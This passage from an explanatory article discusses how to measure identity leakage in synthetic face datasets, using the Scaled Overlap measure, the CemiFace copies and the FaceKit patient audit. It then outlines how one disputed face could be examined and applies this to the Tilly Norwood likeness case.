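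Borsukiewicz and colleagues also compared real people with one another. For people in CASIA-WebFace, EdgeFace typically gave the closest photograph of someone else a higher score than the closest CemiFace image. Both scores were usually above the threshold, so the standard test would also count the real celebrities in CASIA-WebFace as leaked identities of one another.

### Scaled Overlap

That comparison suggests a better question, which is whether generated faces are closer to real people than real strangers are. Borsukiewicz and colleagues turned it into a measure called Scaled Overlap (SO). For every generated image, they record the score of the most similar real photograph. For every real photograph, they record the score of the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection. All the scores are averages over the five matchers. Then

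SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

where f_S(x) describes how common a closest-match score of x is among the generated images, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose closest stranger scores below x. The integral runs over all possible similarity scores, from −1 to 1. The result is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen generated image has a closer match in the collection than a randomly chosen real photograph has among strangers.

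Suppose four real photographs score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 against their closest strangers, and three generated images score 0.42, 0.48 and 0.60 against their closest matches. The generated scores exceed one, two and four of the real scores, which is 7 of 12 comparisons, so SO is 58. SO would be 50 if generated faces were exactly as close to the collection as its own strangers are to one another. Because only the order of the scores matters, no match threshold is needed.

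The measure adapts an older test for copied data that compares generated samples with real ones held out of training. Developers often hold no data out, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues used other people in the training collection for comparison instead.

To check the measure, they planted leakage in it. They took 100,000 HyperFace images, mixed in a chosen percentage of real photographs, and removed those photographs from the real collection before scoring. A planted photograph of a celebrity stands in for a generated face that reproduces a training identity, since other pictures of the same celebrity remain in the collection. SO rose in a straight line with the planted share p:

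SO(p) = (1 − p) × SO of the generated images + p × SO of the planted images

The definition guarantees a straight line for any mixture, so the FFHQ result is more useful. The researchers treated each FFHQ photograph as a different person, so the planted photographs acted as new strangers. They pointed to a score of 50, as they should if that value is neutral.

An SO above 50 is evidence of leakage, but a dataset can score below 50 even when many of its images reproduce training identities. Suppose its ordinary images score 20, which is typical of the image-level results, and every image that reproduces a training identity scores the maximum of 100. Under the formula, the total reaches 50 only when 37.5% of the images reproduce someone.

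### Three datasets above the neutral value

Borsukiewicz and colleagues calculated SO at the image level, using single pictures, and at the identity level, comparing each real or invented person's average embedding across all their pictures. The identity-level version gave clearer results. The table shows the seven highest identity-level scores among the 36 pairings and one from the bottom of the ranking.

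| Dataset | Real collection | What the generator took from it | Image-level SO | Identity-level SO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | identities for conditioning | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | photographs and person labels | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | photographs and person labels | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | nothing | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | identities for conditioning | 27.5 | 45.3 |
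| IDNet | WebFace4M | nothing | 29.2 | 44.9 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | photographs | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | photographs | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Only three pairings exceed 50, and in all three the generator had used the real collection. This is modest evidence, because the same was true of 16 of the 36 pairings, and the top three would all fall among those 16 by chance about one time in 13. Comparing one synthetic dataset's scores against different real collections is more convincing. SFace2 scores 68.5 against CASIA-WebFace, whose people served as labels for its generator, and 42.4 against WebFace4M, which the generator never used. Some leakage from CASIA-WebFace is unsurprising, because a generator that learns a label for each real person is trained to draw that person.

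IDNet's 57.1 is a weaker case. IDNet has about 100 pictures of each invented person, compared with 47 of each real person in CASIA-WebFace, so its averages are slightly less noisy. That would raise its score a little even without leakage. But mislabelled photographs in the real collection make some supposed strangers score as the same person, which lowers SO. Borsukiewicz and colleagues would therefore put the acceptable limit slightly below 50.

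The scores below 50 are hard to interpret. IDiff-Face scored 47.6 against a collection it had no connection with, higher than several pairings where leakage was possible. Against CelebA, all nine datasets scored 2.3 or less. The researchers don't give a cause. If the photographs in CelebA differ from the generated images in cropping or quality, every similarity would drop, and real photographs of uninvolved people from another source might also score far below 50. A score of 50 is neutral only for faces pictured in the same way as those in the collection.

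### The real photographs inside CemiFace

CemiFace had the highest score, and when the researchers looked at its closest matches, they found that some of the images were real photographs. Each invented person has 55 pictures, and numbers 51 to 55 are copies of one of the real photographs used to steer the generator. CemiFace's developers had followed DCFace in repeating one picture five times, which pulls the average of a person's images towards it, but DCFace repeats a generated picture.

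Borsukiewicz and colleagues removed the five copies from every invented person and recalculated SO. The new scores were 0.89 at the identity level and 0.49 at the image level (89 and 49 on a scale from 0 to 100). Unrelated real photographs would produce the same image-level score, so a typical generated CemiFace picture is no closer to a real person than another celebrity is, but the average of the 50 pictures is much closer.

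Each CemiFace picture departs from the person it depicts in its own way, through pose, blur or distortion, and the method deliberately reduces similarity to the target to make the pictures harder training examples. Averaging the pictures cancels much of that variation and keeps what they share, including the identity used to generate them. Someone with only one picture might therefore be unable to connect it with anyone, while someone with all 50 might be able to identify the person.

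The two CemiFace rows in the table also distinguish two ways an identity can enter a generated face. The generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and its score against that dataset is 44.4. The identities it was given to draw came from WebFace4M, where the score is 93.3, so an audit of the training photographs alone would have missed the largest leak in the study.

Ordinary quality checks had missed it too. In their 2025 survey, Borsukiewicz and colleagues listed preventing identity leakage first among seven requirements for synthetic datasets. They also named CemiFace as one of the two best publicly available datasets, because a matcher trained on it reached an average accuracy of 93.22% on real test photographs. Having real people in the data would not lower that accuracy and might well raise it.

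### Does a mixed neighbourhood show a blend?

SO measures how close a generated face comes to real people, but not how many of them it resembles. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found six to eight people among the ten real photographs closest to a synthetic image, and take this as a sign that most synthetic images draw on several identities. The exceptions are consistent with the SO results. A single person dominated the ten closest CASIA-WebFace photographs for 6.6% of SFace2 images and 5.6% of IDNet images, compared with under 5% for most datasets. When the images were compared with WebFace4M, which contains far more people, the figure was 4.4% for CemiFace and at most 0.7% for the others.

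A lack of photographs can't explain the low figures for CASIA-WebFace, since 99.7% of its people have at least ten. But the count doesn't show that the generator blended anyone. A photograph of a real woman who isn't in the collection would also have ten closest photographs in it, probably of several people who look somewhat like her, even though she isn't a blend of them.

The count needs to be compared with the same measurement on new real faces. If the ten photographs closest to a new real face also typically show six to eight different people, the result for generated faces is what any unfamiliar face produces. If they typically showed nine, the generated faces would resemble particular people more closely than new real faces do. If they showed four, the generated faces would resemble more people than real ones do, which would be the first sign of mixing in this kind of data.

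The researchers also argue for memorisation on the grounds that the generated faces included very close matches to a real collection mainly when the generator had trained on that collection. If generators only learned what faces look like in general, they say, close matches should be equally common for every collection. That doesn't quite follow, because a generator also learns the lighting, cropping and image quality of its training photographs, and these have some effect on face matchers.

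### Patients the generator never saw

Using a reference group of people from the same source, pictured in the same way, avoids most of these problems. The privacy audit in *FaceKit* uses 661 patients as its reference group. The generator its developers distribute was trained on photographs of all their patients, so for the audit they trained a second generator of the same design without those 661.

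The audit generated 4,785 images, five for each held-out photograph, and the software detected a face in 4,746 of them. The table shows how many of them were as close to a training photograph as the closest 1%, 5% or 20% of the held-out photographs.

| Held-out real photographs within the distance | Generated faces, ArcFace | Generated faces, AdaFace | Generated faces, LVFace | Generated faces, visual similarity |
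|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

With all three matchers, generated faces were less likely than new real patients to come close to a training patient. The last column uses LPIPS, a measure of how alike two pictures look overall. In this collection, LPIPS could barely distinguish two photographs of the same patient from photographs of two different patients. By LPIPS, the generated faces were closer to the training photographs than the held-out ones were. The generator had learned the general look of the training photographs, but there was no sign in the matchers' results that it had reproduced the patients' identities.

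The developers expected that diseases with few patients might be more exposed, but the number of training patients, which ranged from 13 to 242 per disease, made no detectable difference. The estimates for the four smallest groups were too uncertain to rule out an effect.

Some doubt remains about rare cases. The matchers place this generator's faces somewhat apart from real ones, which makes all of them less likely to come close to a real person and could hide a few that do. At the strictest setting, 0.17% is about eight faces, while chance would produce 47 if generated faces behaved like real ones. The percentages aren't enough to tell whether any of the eight is a recognisable patient. A separate summary measure found a slight shift towards the training patients as a group, significant for one of the three matchers. The developers also note that they haven't directly audited the generator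 they distribute, which trained on 4,559 photographs instead of 3,602, and that a stronger attack might find more.

FaceKit's result differs sharply from CemiFace's, probably in large part because of how each generator was steered. CemiFace's generator received a real person's identity and drew that person, while FaceKit's received the name of a disease. FaceKit's training set also had only about 1.4 photographs per patient, whereas the attack by Webster and colleagues on StyleGAN worked best for people with hundreds.

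### Examining one disputed face

All of these measurements describe whole datasets. Someone who believes a particular generated face is their own needs a different kind of examination. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that SO was not designed for single images, for which they recommend comparing individual scores from several matchers and checking the pictures by eye. There seems to be no standard procedure, but the evidence suggests what one should include.

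An investigation should begin by establishing which pictures are in dispute, who picked them and from how many. Somebody who scrolls through 100 pictures of an invented character and finds one that looks like them has made 100 comparisons. If each picture had a 1% chance of looking like them and the chances were independent, at least one would do so 63% of the time. Selection among people matters more than selection among pictures, because the person who complains is the one who noticed a likeness, out of everyone who could have. If ten million people could have come forward and a matcher's false match rate is one in a million, about ten of them would match the face by chance. Even if the face had certainly been copied from one of the ten million, a match alone would give the complainant only about a one in eleven chance of being that person.

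The examiner would then score the disputed pictures against several recent photographs of the complainant, using several matchers with different designs and training data. If the matchers agree, the resemblance is less likely to be a quirk of one network. Using several photographs helps the examiner distinguish a likeness to the person from a likeness to one picture. A likeness to one picture, including its pose and lighting, would point to memorisation.

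The scores need a baseline from people who cannot have influenced the face. They should match the complainant in sex, age and ethnicity, and their photographs should be of similar quality. Ideally the examiner would know that the generator never trained on them. If m of N such people score at least as high as the complainant, then

p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

is the probability of ranking that high by luck. With 2 out of 999, p is 0.3%. This is valid for a complainant chosen without looking at the face. For one who came forward because of the likeness it is far too small, and the calculation for ten million people is the relevant one. A high rank is necessary for the claim to be credible, but it is never enough.

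People who know the complainant should judge the likeness, since strangers are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and friends are rather better. The test should be blind, with the examiner showing friends the disputed face among other generated faces of the same type, without naming anyone, and asking whether any of them looks like somebody they know. Friends of a few similar-looking people should take the same test. If they also see their own friend in the disputed face, then the face resembles many people, not just the complainant. A blind test is hardly possible once the dispute is in the news.

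None of this reveals the cause of the resemblance, so the examiner also needs the records of how the face was made. The prompts and any uploaded reference pictures would show whether a user had asked for the complainant's likeness. A search of the training data, by face as well as by name, would show whether the generator had trained on the complainant's photographs. Even if it had, those photographs may not have influenced the face, because a large training set contains most famous people and a given face doesn't reproduce all of them.

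The most direct test of cause is to retrain the model without the complainant's photographs and generate from the same noise and prompts. If the likeness stays, those photographs did not produce it. Retraining changes every face a little, so the test also needs a second model, retrained with the same number of somebody else's photographs removed. If the complainant's photographs caused the likeness, it should fade only in the model trained without them. Removing random photographs would not work as a comparison, because other pictures of the same people would remain.

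| Explanation | Similarity to the complainant | Prompts and reference pictures | Model retrained without the complainant's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | very close to one photograph | need not mention them | the copy disappears |
| Identity leakage | close to many photographs | need not mention them | the likeness fades |
| Requested by name | close to many photographs | contain the name | the likeness fades |
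| Requested by picture | close to many photographs | include the picture | the likeness may remain |
| Chance | close to many photographs | do not mention them | the likeness remains |

Only the last column separates identity leakage from chance. Retraining is affordable for a generator of the size used in FaceKit, but for a large commercial model it would cost more than almost any such dispute is worth. A cheaper experiment is to continue training a released model on the complainant's photographs and check whether the disputed face becomes more like them. That would show that the photographs can produce the likeness, but not whether they caused the original resemblance.

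### The Tilly Norwood dispute

Much of this has been left undone in the dispute over Tilly Norwood, a fictional AI-generated "actress" created by Particle6, a London production company founded by Eline van der Velden. According to STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, the 28-year-old performer Briony Monroe saw a striking likeness to herself in the character, as did people around her. Particle6 denied having used her likeness, image, voice or personal data and called the resemblance coincidental. The performers' union Equity is supporting Monroe. In a statement carried by The Laconia Daily Sun, it said that she believes the character includes her image and performance, and criticised the lack of transparency about how it was made.

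Monroe's claim concerns one medieval-themed image from the character's Instagram page, and she remarked that the face changes in every clip and picture. This makes the likeness weaker evidence of reproduction, because each new picture of a character with no fixed face could resemble somebody by chance. An examiner could measure how much the face varies by scoring the published pictures against one another for similarity. If they often fail to match, it makes more sense to ask whose face appears in the medieval image than whose face the character has.

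Van der Velden's account of the design also fits a chance resemblance. She told Priestley, in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, that the company used publicly available tools, went through almost 2,000 iterations, and didn't want to infringe on anyone's likeness. In a Hollywood Reporter interview quoted in Celebitchy's *Creator of AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood*, she said she used text prompts to work towards a face that would represent Britain, appeal around the world and "not look too specific". A face chosen for being unspecific probably lies in the crowded central part of face space, where it has many near neighbours. If so, a number of young British women might reasonably see themselves in it.

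None of this shows that Monroe is wrong. Her photographs may be in the training data of the tools Particle6 used, and the company can't rule that out because it didn't build them. Its denial can cover only what its own staff typed and uploaded. Both sides could be right if the company never asked for her face and a model trained partly on her photographs produced something close to it.

In the same interview, van der Velden said that everyone is in the training data, but that a model doesn't use a person's data unless someone prompts it for that person. The evidence contradicts the second claim as a general rule. Webster and colleagues identified people in StyleGAN's training set from generated faces that nobody had requested, and many image generators have no prompt. The claim may often be right about a typical face from a very large model, since any one person's influence is likely to be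 small, but it can't be relied on for a particular face.

Apparently no one has published a blind test with Monroe's friends or a comparison by face matchers. Both would be cheap, though the blind test would be difficult because most people who know her have presumably heard of the case by now. Particle6 could also help establish whether any copying was deliberate by releasing its prompts, reference pictures and intermediate versions of the face. If Monroe's name and photographs appear nowhere in them, a deliberate copy would be very unlikely. Euronews' *Controversial AI 'actress' Tilly Norwood to make feature film debut* (2026) reports that the character is to appear in its first feature film, so the question is still relevant.

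It is still unclear whether Monroe's photographs influenced a face that nobody meant to be hers, and only the developers of the underlying tools could investigate this. A developer who kept the training data could search it for her photographs and could, in principle, retrain the model without them. An outsider can do neither. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a view that the training data is a "black box" and that even a model's developer doesn't know where its output comes from, which is true of a developer who looks only at the output. Membership tests, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether it trained on given photographs, might help if the tool allows enough access, but a positive result would show only that her pictures were in the data.

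Without the training data, an examiner could establish that the picture resembles Monroe, how unusual such a resemblance is among comparable women, and whether her friends recognise her in it. The examiner couldn't tell a faint trace of her photographs from a coincidence, because both would produce the same picture, scores and reactions. If a search of the data found no photograph of her, the likeness would have to be a coincidence or come from something a user supplied. If the search found some, answering the question would still require retraining the model without them.
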